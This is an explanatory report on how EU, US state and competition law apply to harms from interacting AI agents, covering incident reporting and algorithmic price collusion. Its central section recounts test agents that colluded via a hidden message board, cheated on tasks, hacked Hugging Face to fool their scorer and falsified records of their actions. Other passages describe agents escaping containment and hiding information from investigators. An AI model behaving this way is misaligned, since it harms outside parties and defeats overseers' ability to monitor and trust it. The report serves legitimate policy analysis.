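Two other provisions deal with interaction more directly. Under the robustness rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. This rule gives "general" coverage of group failures, but it is unclear whether that includes the hospital's problem. System A's new ratings are more accurate than the old ones, so they are hardly errors. System C's vendor may still have to deal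 with them, because the new ratings are arguably inconsistent with the old alarm settings.

Engineers often define robustness more broadly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness includes coping with data that differ from the training data, such as images from a hospital's new X-ray machine. A model can cause such a difference itself through a feedback loop, in which its outputs affect its later inputs.

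Article 15(4) has a rule on feedback loops, but it covers only systems that keep learning after release, and only the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The booksellers' programs formed a feedback loop but did not learn, so the rule would not have applied to them even if they had been high-risk AI systems.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says this must include, "where relevant", an analysis of interaction with other AI systems. The Commission's *Recital 155* page adds that these include other devices and software. A binding law therefore explicitly mentions interaction, though only for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't say when an interaction is relevant, but System A's ratings seem clearly relevant to System C. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and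 a template for monitoring plans, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

Monitoring depends on what each provider can observe. System C's logs could show that the share of elderly patients with a high rating had fallen from 40% to 25%, but would not show whether somebody had updated System A or the hospital had admitted healthier patients. System A's vendor would know about the update but might never hear about late alarms on the ward.

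Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share such findings when harm involves several systems. CERRE likewise finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications. The hospital could combine the logs, since it uses all four systems and has its own duty to monitor them. But when agents meet on the open internet, they may have no common customer who could combine their logs.

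### Where open-ended duties work

A defender of the Act could reply that it doesn't need to list every failure, because its duties are deliberately open-ended. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process in which providers must also evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals. Read literally, its duty to take measures mentions only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. But once monitoring has revealed a risk, the provider knows about it and must deal with it in the next review. A provider may therefore be excused the first time an unforeseeable failure occurs, but not for letting it happen again.

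This reply is convincing for slow failures that leave signs in a provider's own data. If System C's vendor notices the fall in high ratings, it can ask the hospital for an explanation and adjust the alarm settings. The booksellers' price spiral was also slow enough to catch. Weekly checks would have found the book at about $528 after seven rounds and $2,791 after fourteen, long before the price reached millions.

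The reply is much weaker for fast failures. If the two programs had changed their prices every second instead of once a day, the same 52 rounds would have taken less than a minute. A price limit would have worked at either speed, but only if a seller had set it before the spiral began.

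## Must failures caused by interacting agents be reported?

The EU AI Act requires some companies to report "serious incidents", and a failure among several AI agents can count as one. Whether it does depends mainly on the harm it causes and on whether the model or system is already on the market. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing helped break into another company's systems. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident.

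### Two duties that share a definition

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the deadlines start only when the provider has also found a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

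Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that these deadlines include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

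Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49). As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

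Some of this wording suits failures caused by interacting agents. An "incident" need not involve a malfunction, so agents that work as intended can still cause one. The word "indirectly" can also cover a system that contributed only one step to the harm.

The list of harms is a bigger obstacle. If sellers' agents collude, customers pay too much, but that is probably not "serious harm to property". A blackout like the one in the energy example would disrupt critical infrastructure, but if the power came back the same night, the disruption would hardly be irreversible. Article 73 would not apply to the energy agents anyway, because they are not high-risk.

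The definition describes incidents of an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies it to *models*, which the Act treats separately from systems. On a strict reading, a model's developer must report only when a system running the model has an incident. On a looser reading, "system" in the definition means "model" when Article 55 applies. The two readings give different results if, for example, someone steals a model that no system is running. The choice matters less for agents, because an agent is itself an AI system and a model can do little harm until a system runs it.

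### One system and one event

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argued that the draft is written as if a single system causes each incident and a single event causes the harm. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation. They want the guidance to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from AI systems interacting, and that harm can build up over many events. They also want outsiders to be allowed to report incidents.

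The hospital example supports the first request. Suppose an update to System A lowers a patient's risk rating, System C raises the alarm too late as a result, and the patient dies. System C's vendor checks its logs and finds that the alarm sounded when it should have for that rating. System A's vendor finds that the new rating was more accurate than the old one. Each could honestly conclude that its system was not a likely cause, and then the ten-day deadline would never start for either. One sentence in the guidance could make that conclusion much harder to defend, since the Act's definition already includes indirect causes.

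The examples Fernández Ashman and colleagues give are less convincing. They cite pricing software at German filling stations, but Article 73 doesn't apply to it because it isn't high-risk, and the Commission's guidance can't extend the law to new products. They also cite a 2025 cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. That would fall under Article 55, because Claude is a general-purpose model. They also describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026, although only the Act is binding.

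The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the criticism remains unanswered. This is less urgent now because Article 73 will apply to very little until the postponed high-risk requirements begin. Until then, the duty on model developers is the one that matters.

### How 700 agents broke into Hugging Face

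The July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of agents causing harm together. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, which evaluates AI models.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, and it had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

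One agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message on an internal service that all the agents could reach. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one of them became a coordinator that sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

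Many of these agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it. They gained control of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved any score.

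This was collusion, because the agents' cooperation defeated a rule meant to keep them apart. It was also emergent behaviour, because Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on after another agent wrote "GO". Other agents read the messages, judged the project unethical and left.

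The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to early warnings, so most of what is known about that response comes from the company. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the group's report.

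### When OpenAI knew

A duty to report "without undue delay" depends on when the company became aware of the incident. OpenAI's account, together with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents using the message board, but staff on call let the test continue |
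| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |

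If the Code's five-day deadline ran from 20 July, it ended on 25 July. An earlier starting point is hard to defend, because OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents. But the alert of 27 June came almost two weeks before the break-in, and a report then might have helped to prevent it. The Act did not clearly require such a report, because Article 3(49) does not include warning signs like the message board, and none of the harms it lists had yet occurred.

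The sequence also shows that the victim and the provider can each have only part of the information about an incident. For at least three days, Hugging Face knew about an attack that OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, had not noticed. A reporting duty that falls only on the provider can't help during such a period.

### Whether the break-in was a serious incident

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack, but companies may report incidents voluntarily. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the attack is arguably not covered by the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was no serious damage to property or breach of fundamental rights.

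The best reply, which they also mention, is that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though those guidelines are not binding either. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets its own deadline for reporting such breaches, so the company would find it awkward to argue that they never need reporting. A developer that hadn't signed could argue this more easily.

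The data theft might also make the incident reportable. EU data-protection law protects a fundamental right, so a leak of personal data could be one of the listed harms. OpenAI describes what the agents took as limited private data, and at least some of it was material for testing AI models. This argument fails unless the stolen data included information about identifiable people.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The second point matters more for agents in general, because a reporting duty that depends on how much harm results will not cover a group of agents that escapes its limits but is stopped in time, even if the next group behaves the same way and is not stopped.

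### Models that are never released

A separate dispute concerns the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI describes as an internal research model not intended for public release. MLex (2026) reports that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not on the market or in service.

The Act's definitions support the same conclusion. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act defines a provider as a party that places a model on the EU market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, who writes for the European policy think tank cep, therefore thinks that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules.

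There are several arguments on the other side:

**A released model also took part.** The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. OpenAI says that agents running on this model reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The research exemption can't easily apply to a model already on the market.

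**The test reached the real world.** The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, so the literal wording may not fit. But laboratory work is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory, and that reason doesn't apply to a test that reached the real world.

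**Internal use is not always exempt.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 partly supports this, as it exempts a developer's own model if the use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. If an internal model breaks into another company's servers, its use may not count as purely internal and could possibly affect people's rights.

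The argument from the released model is the most secure in the July case, but also the narrowest. The internal model drove the main attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol's part might not have been a serious incident by itself. The argument would not apply at all to a test that involved only unreleased models. That would be an odd result, because developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards.

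### Incidents that came to light later

Two other cases suggest that OpenAI interprets its duty narrowly. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

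The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, none of the listed harms occurred and there was probably nothing to report. But the company that decides whether to report also has the best evidence of what its agents did, and outsiders can't easily check its decision.

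The second case is the German wiki on which agents passed one another answers. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it. TNW, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Both seem to draw on the same remarks by a Commission spokesperson, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the remarks were about.

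If OpenAI did report the wiki, it did more than the definition clearly requires. The agents took over a disused website and filled it with messages, but TNW notes that nobody has shown measurable harm. None of the Code's deadlines clearly applies to unintended agent behaviour that causes no damage.

Outside researchers, not OpenAI, brought both cases to light. An authority that waits for reports would not have heard of either in time to act.

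### What the AI Office did

The AI Office can also ask questions without waiting for a report. The reporting duty was already in force in July, but the Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these powers allow it to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

The Commission confirmed on 29 August that it had sent its first formal requests for information. According to Huxiu, they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

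In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of enforcement. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. According to Constantin's summary of the story, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests.

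*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had since asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office would not need to ask the first of these questions if the reporting duty worked well, because it would already know roughly how many serious incidents there had been. It also asked about the companies' general safety practices, so the answers may be more useful than separate incident reports. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced any fines or orders to make changes. Several civil-society groups have called on EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

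### The same facts under American state law

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California now requires them too, and New York will follow. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped containment. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

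| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for the gravest harms | National authority | No |
| EU, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Yes, but fines only from August |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public-safety authority if danger is imminent | Yes |
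| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State government, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, from January 2027 |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require serious consequences:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
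- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion needed to qualify as a catastrophe.

The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not require an injury. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

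This comes much closer to the facts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages. The agents did this during a test of hacking, not of deception. It is less clear whether the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which is some evidence that it did. But the falsified passages were small, and the agents were trying to deceive a scorer about how they had solved a puzzle.

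California's officials decided that the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. New York's RAISE Act would probably have led to the same result had it been in force, because its definition is so similar. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition and starting date, and a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known breakouts has clearly met this standard. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois won't help with incidents that don't have to be reported.

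California's law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, which avoids the European dispute about unreleased models. The EU's list of harms is broader, but its reporting duty may not apply until a model is on the market. An incident like the one at Hugging Face can therefore fall outside both laws, because the harm was too small for California's and the model may have been too new for the EU's.

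### If the agents had belonged to ten companies

All 700 attacking agents were OpenAI's, which made the case unusually easy to investigate. OpenAI could compare their transcripts, shut the tests down and let outside researchers read the messages.

Suppose instead that ten companies had each contributed 70 agents, all running on released models. Each developer would have to notice that its agents were involved, decide whether 70 agents out of 700 had "indirectly" led to a serious incident, and report on its own schedule. A developer whose agents had only passed on messages might decide that they had not. The AI Office could combine whatever reports it received, an advantage over Article 73, under which reports about the same incident can go to authorities in several countries. But it would still depend on each company to recognise its own agents among hundreds with invented names.

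Some of the ten might have no duty to report. If four of them had built their agents on models below the threshold for systemic risk, Article 55 would not apply to 280 of the 700 agents. The AI Office would then have to reconstruct the agents' conversation without reports on those 280.

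## Does competition law reach collusion that nobody agreed to?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 is likely to require a report if sellers' AI agents collude and customers overpay. Competition law looks more promising because it prohibits price-fixing in every industry, whether people or software set the prices. But its main rules apply only when competitors have agreed or knowingly cooperated, and pricing agents can reach high prices without doing either.

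### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts take this to require some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a federal appeal about hotel prices, the Third Circuit looked for a "meeting of minds" or something similar. If a court finds that competitors agreed to fix prices, it doesn't need to ask whether the agreement harmed anyone.

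Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is slightly broader because it covers both agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition but don't reach an agreement. The UK has a similar rule. A concerted practice is easier to prove than a contract, but it still requires some direct or indirect contact between the competitors.

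Both systems allow a company to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. If two petrol stations face each other across a road, each owner knows that the other will match a price cut at once, so both may keep their prices high. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. One practical reason is that a judge can order the owners to stop meeting, but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

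### Four ways for software to be involved

The legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke divided algorithmic collusion into four scenarios. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) applies them to AI agents. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains how the law treats the scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Does current law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Yes |
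| Hub and spoke | Competitors rely on the same software or data service | Often, especially if it uses their confidential data |
| Predictable agent | Each company separately programs its software to react to rivals' prices | Probably not, without some contact |
| Autonomous machine | Agents told to maximise profit learn to keep prices high | Probably not, unless the agents communicate |

A British case from 2016 fits the messenger scenario. Two companies that sold posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software accordingly, but the agreement would have been the same offence without the software.

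The EU's leading case on a shared system, *Eturas*, dates from the same year. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system whose operator capped the discounts they could give. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency could be liable, even without speaking to another agency, if it knew of the cap and had not publicly distanced itself from it.

Two Amazon booksellers used programs that drove the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million. Both sellers behaved predictably, and each had chosen its own pricing rule, so there was no agreement to prosecute, no matter how high the price rose.

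Whether competition law reaches collusion between autonomous agents depends largely on whether they exchange messages. Anthropic's pricing agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel. If employees had written those messages, the agreement would be an ordinary cartel. Addleshaw Goddard thinks holding companies responsible for such conversations would be new but consistent with existing case law. A company could then be liable for an agreement that none of its staff had read. Investigators would still have to find the messages, and the CMA cites an experiment in which agents hid forbidden information in a remark about the weather.

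The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether authorities could object when AI agents tacitly collude on their own, without direct contact or a meeting of minds.

### How prices stay high without communication

Economists explain tacit collusion as a game that sellers repeat indefinitely. Suppose two sellers charge a high price and each earns 50 a round. If one undercuts the other slightly, it wins every customer and earns 100 in that round. The other responds by cutting its price to cost, and both earn nothing from then on.

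Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of 1 earned in the next round. A patient seller has a δ close to 1. Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50 ÷ (1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 100. With a δ of 0.4, the high price is worth only 83, so the seller undercuts. With a δ of 0.6, it is worth 125, so the seller doesn't. In general, collusion can last if:

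δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here the threshold is (100 − 50) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.5.

Sellers can punish undercutting through prices alone, without communicating. A seller that sees a lower price can match it, and the rival learns from its own lost profit that undercutting didn't pay. Neither has to make a threat or know who the other is.

Software that changes prices quickly makes the condition easier to meet. A seller that values profits a year away at 10% less than today's has a δ of 0.9 if prices change once a year, but about 0.9997 if they change daily. The condition is harder to meet with more sellers, because if n sellers share the collusive profit of 100 equally, the threshold for δ is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five sellers and 0.9 for ten.

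By this arithmetic, even ten sellers that reprice daily are patient enough to collude. Their main difficulty is reaching a high price together, because competitive pricing is also stable at any δ. The formula can't predict which outcome the programs will settle on, so economists turned to experiments.

### The early evidence

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. A 2020 experiment by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello made it a major topic. In the experiment, two simple programs competed in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each possible price in each situation and updates it after every round. They could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round.

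In the main version, prices settled after an average of 850,000 rounds. The programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment that the programs had learned on their own.

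Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the same effect at German petrol stations. They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in their main comparison, where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This is the source of the 28% increase mentioned earlier.

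That comparison is the best field evidence for tacit collusion, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. It doesn't prove that the programs colluded, because the researchers couldn't inspect the software. Some pairs of stations may also have bought it from the same supplier, which would make them a hub-and-spoke case.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then repeated the simulated market with agents running on GPT-4. Over 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices and profits and wrote notes for its own later use, but could not contact its rival. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but were lower with the set that reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM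 Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the researchers also examined whether the agents reasoned about the risk of a price war.

### High prices without any threat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) cast doubt on the idea that learned punishment keeps prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they reproduced the results of Calvano and colleagues, then stopped the programs from learning and tested them again. The high prices were robust, but the retaliation deterred only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, and prices stayed high because the programs had stopped trying them.

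Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found more evidence of punishment with a newer learning method. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting for one round unprofitable. In the others, a seller could gain by undercutting, but typically only by hundredths of a per cent. Programs can therefore learn to punish undercutting enough to deter it, but high prices alone don't show that the threat of punishment is sustaining them.

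Programs can even reach high prices by making the same mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for sellers that repeatedly estimate demand and then choose the price that looks best. In a made-up example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. If each correctly chooses the most profitable price given the other's, both charge $33.33 and earn $2,222 each.

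Now suppose that each seller ignores the other's price when it estimates demand, and the two happen to raise and lower their prices together. When both add a dollar, each loses two sales because of its own increase and gains one because of its rival's. Each seller therefore concludes that raising its price by a dollar loses it only one sale, and that its best price is $50, at which it earns $2,500.

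A cartel would also have chosen $50. Either seller could cut its price to $37.50 and earn $2,812.50 if the rival did not respond, but neither does so because it cannot see this opportunity from its estimate. Neither seller threatens or reacts to the other, so strictly speaking this isn't even tacit collusion. The example is extreme because the sellers are perfectly synchronised, but the paper's results don't depend on that.

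### Is laboratory collusion too slow or fragile to matter?

The objection that programs learn to collude too slowly was once strong. A shop that changed its prices daily would need more than 2,300 years to complete 850,000 rounds. Frick's programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study in which programs using neural networks also reached collusion faster than those using simple tables. Slowness is no longer a strong objection for language-model agents, which start with knowledge of how markets work. Some of those tested by Huang and colleagues colluded within ten rounds.

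A better objection is that this kind of collusion is fragile. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that collusion depended on the particular pair of programs that had trained together. The CMA also cites work by Keppo and colleagues, who found that larger and more varied groups of agents were less likely to collude.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) questions experiments on algorithmic collusion because one researcher usually chooses the settings for both pricing programs. When the paper treated that choice as a game between self-interested designers, prices fluctuated and were only slightly above the competitive level. On this view, steady high prices may be a sign that the designers themselves colluded.

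These results come mostly from older kinds of program and may not carry over to language models. In *Sticky Collusion*, pairs of agents often began colluding again after one was replaced. The German petrol stations are also a real market, where separate owners presumably chose their own software. The risk of collusion is probably greatest where two or three sellers offer the same product at public prices, and small where dozens of different agents compete.

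### Two rulings on the same hotel software

American courts have mainly dealt with shared software. Two federal appeals courts reached different results about Cendyn's program, which recommends hotel room prices.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests complained that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had all licensed Cendyn's pricing program and that prices then rose. The hotels had started using it at different times over a decade and could reject its recommendations, though the guests said Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the program used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

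The judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm, since rival hotels could buy the same research and still compete for customers. Even if each hotel knew the others used the program, their parallel choices were not enough for the case to proceed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

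The Ninth Circuit left open whether its answer would have been different if Cendyn had shared confidential data among the hotels, and whether a company restrains trade by giving a third party binding power over its prices. The second question may become important for AI agents, which often set prices themselves rather than advise a manager.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that Cendyn's pricing software processed competitors' non-public data together. They also said that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. A casino hotel would normally cut its prices to attract gamblers. According to the complaint, a Cendyn executive encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

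The Third Circuit ruled in July 2026 that these allegations made a price-fixing agreement plausible, and let the case continue. It did not find that the hotels had colluded. Parallel pricing alone is still not enough in that court, so plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a company's own interest.

The hotels argued that they could not have conspired because they had adopted the program over 14 years. The Third Circuit replied in a footnote that AI tools adapt, so collusion might begin only once more competitors were supplying data. Adopting the program at different times therefore doesn't rule out a conspiracy. But guests must still show that the hotels agreed, not just that the software changed.

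The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts. Claims tend to survive if plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' sensitive information, and to fail if they don't. Claims over agents that only read public prices would therefore tend to fail.

### The RealPage settlement

The US Department of Justice drew a similar line when it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which RealPage accepted without admitting wrongdoing, requires the software to stop using other landlords' non-public data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. A monitor will check compliance.

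Some terms concern the software's design rather than its data. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage must not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and the software can't accept a recommendation automatically unless the landlord has set the range.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May, though its summary calls the approval preliminary. Litigation continues, as a federal court has allowed a group of state attorneys general to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

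The settlement binds only RealPage, which can still use publicly advertised rents. If two landlords built their own agents and each followed the other's advertised rents, the settlement would not apply to them.

### California and New York

California changed its competition law in October 2025 with AB 325, which took effect in 2026. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* explains that the law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as software that two or more people use to process a competitor's data and influence prices. The definition doesn't require the data to be confidential, so a language model that two rival shops use to set prices might qualify if it uses their public prices.

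But using such an algorithm is not an offence by itself. According to CalMatters, the bill prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing somebody into adopting its recommendations. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) questions whether this adds much to the old law. The bigger change may be procedural, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should survive long enough for lawyers to examine the software. According to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law does not affect companies that use their own proprietary tools.

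New York's law covers only housing and targets software that coordinates rents among landlords. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November that a federal court had blocked part of the law, a ruling that could complicate similar laws elsewhere.

### Europe and the UK

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant. The company controls it and so can't escape liability by blaming it. But someone must still prove that there was an agreement or concerted practice. In principle, the Commission could instead accuse several companies of abusing a dominant position they hold together, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls such cases notoriously difficult. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, reports several Commission investigations into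 algorithmic pricing but no finding of an infringement so far.

TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* reports that on 2 March 2026 the UK's CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. The CMA suspects the hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through CoStar's tool, so this case is also about shared data.

Two days later, the CMA published its post on AI and collusion. It told companies not to let rivals' confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see it themselves. It also suggested testing language-model tools and explicitly instructing them not to collude. Such instructions may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion among market agents.

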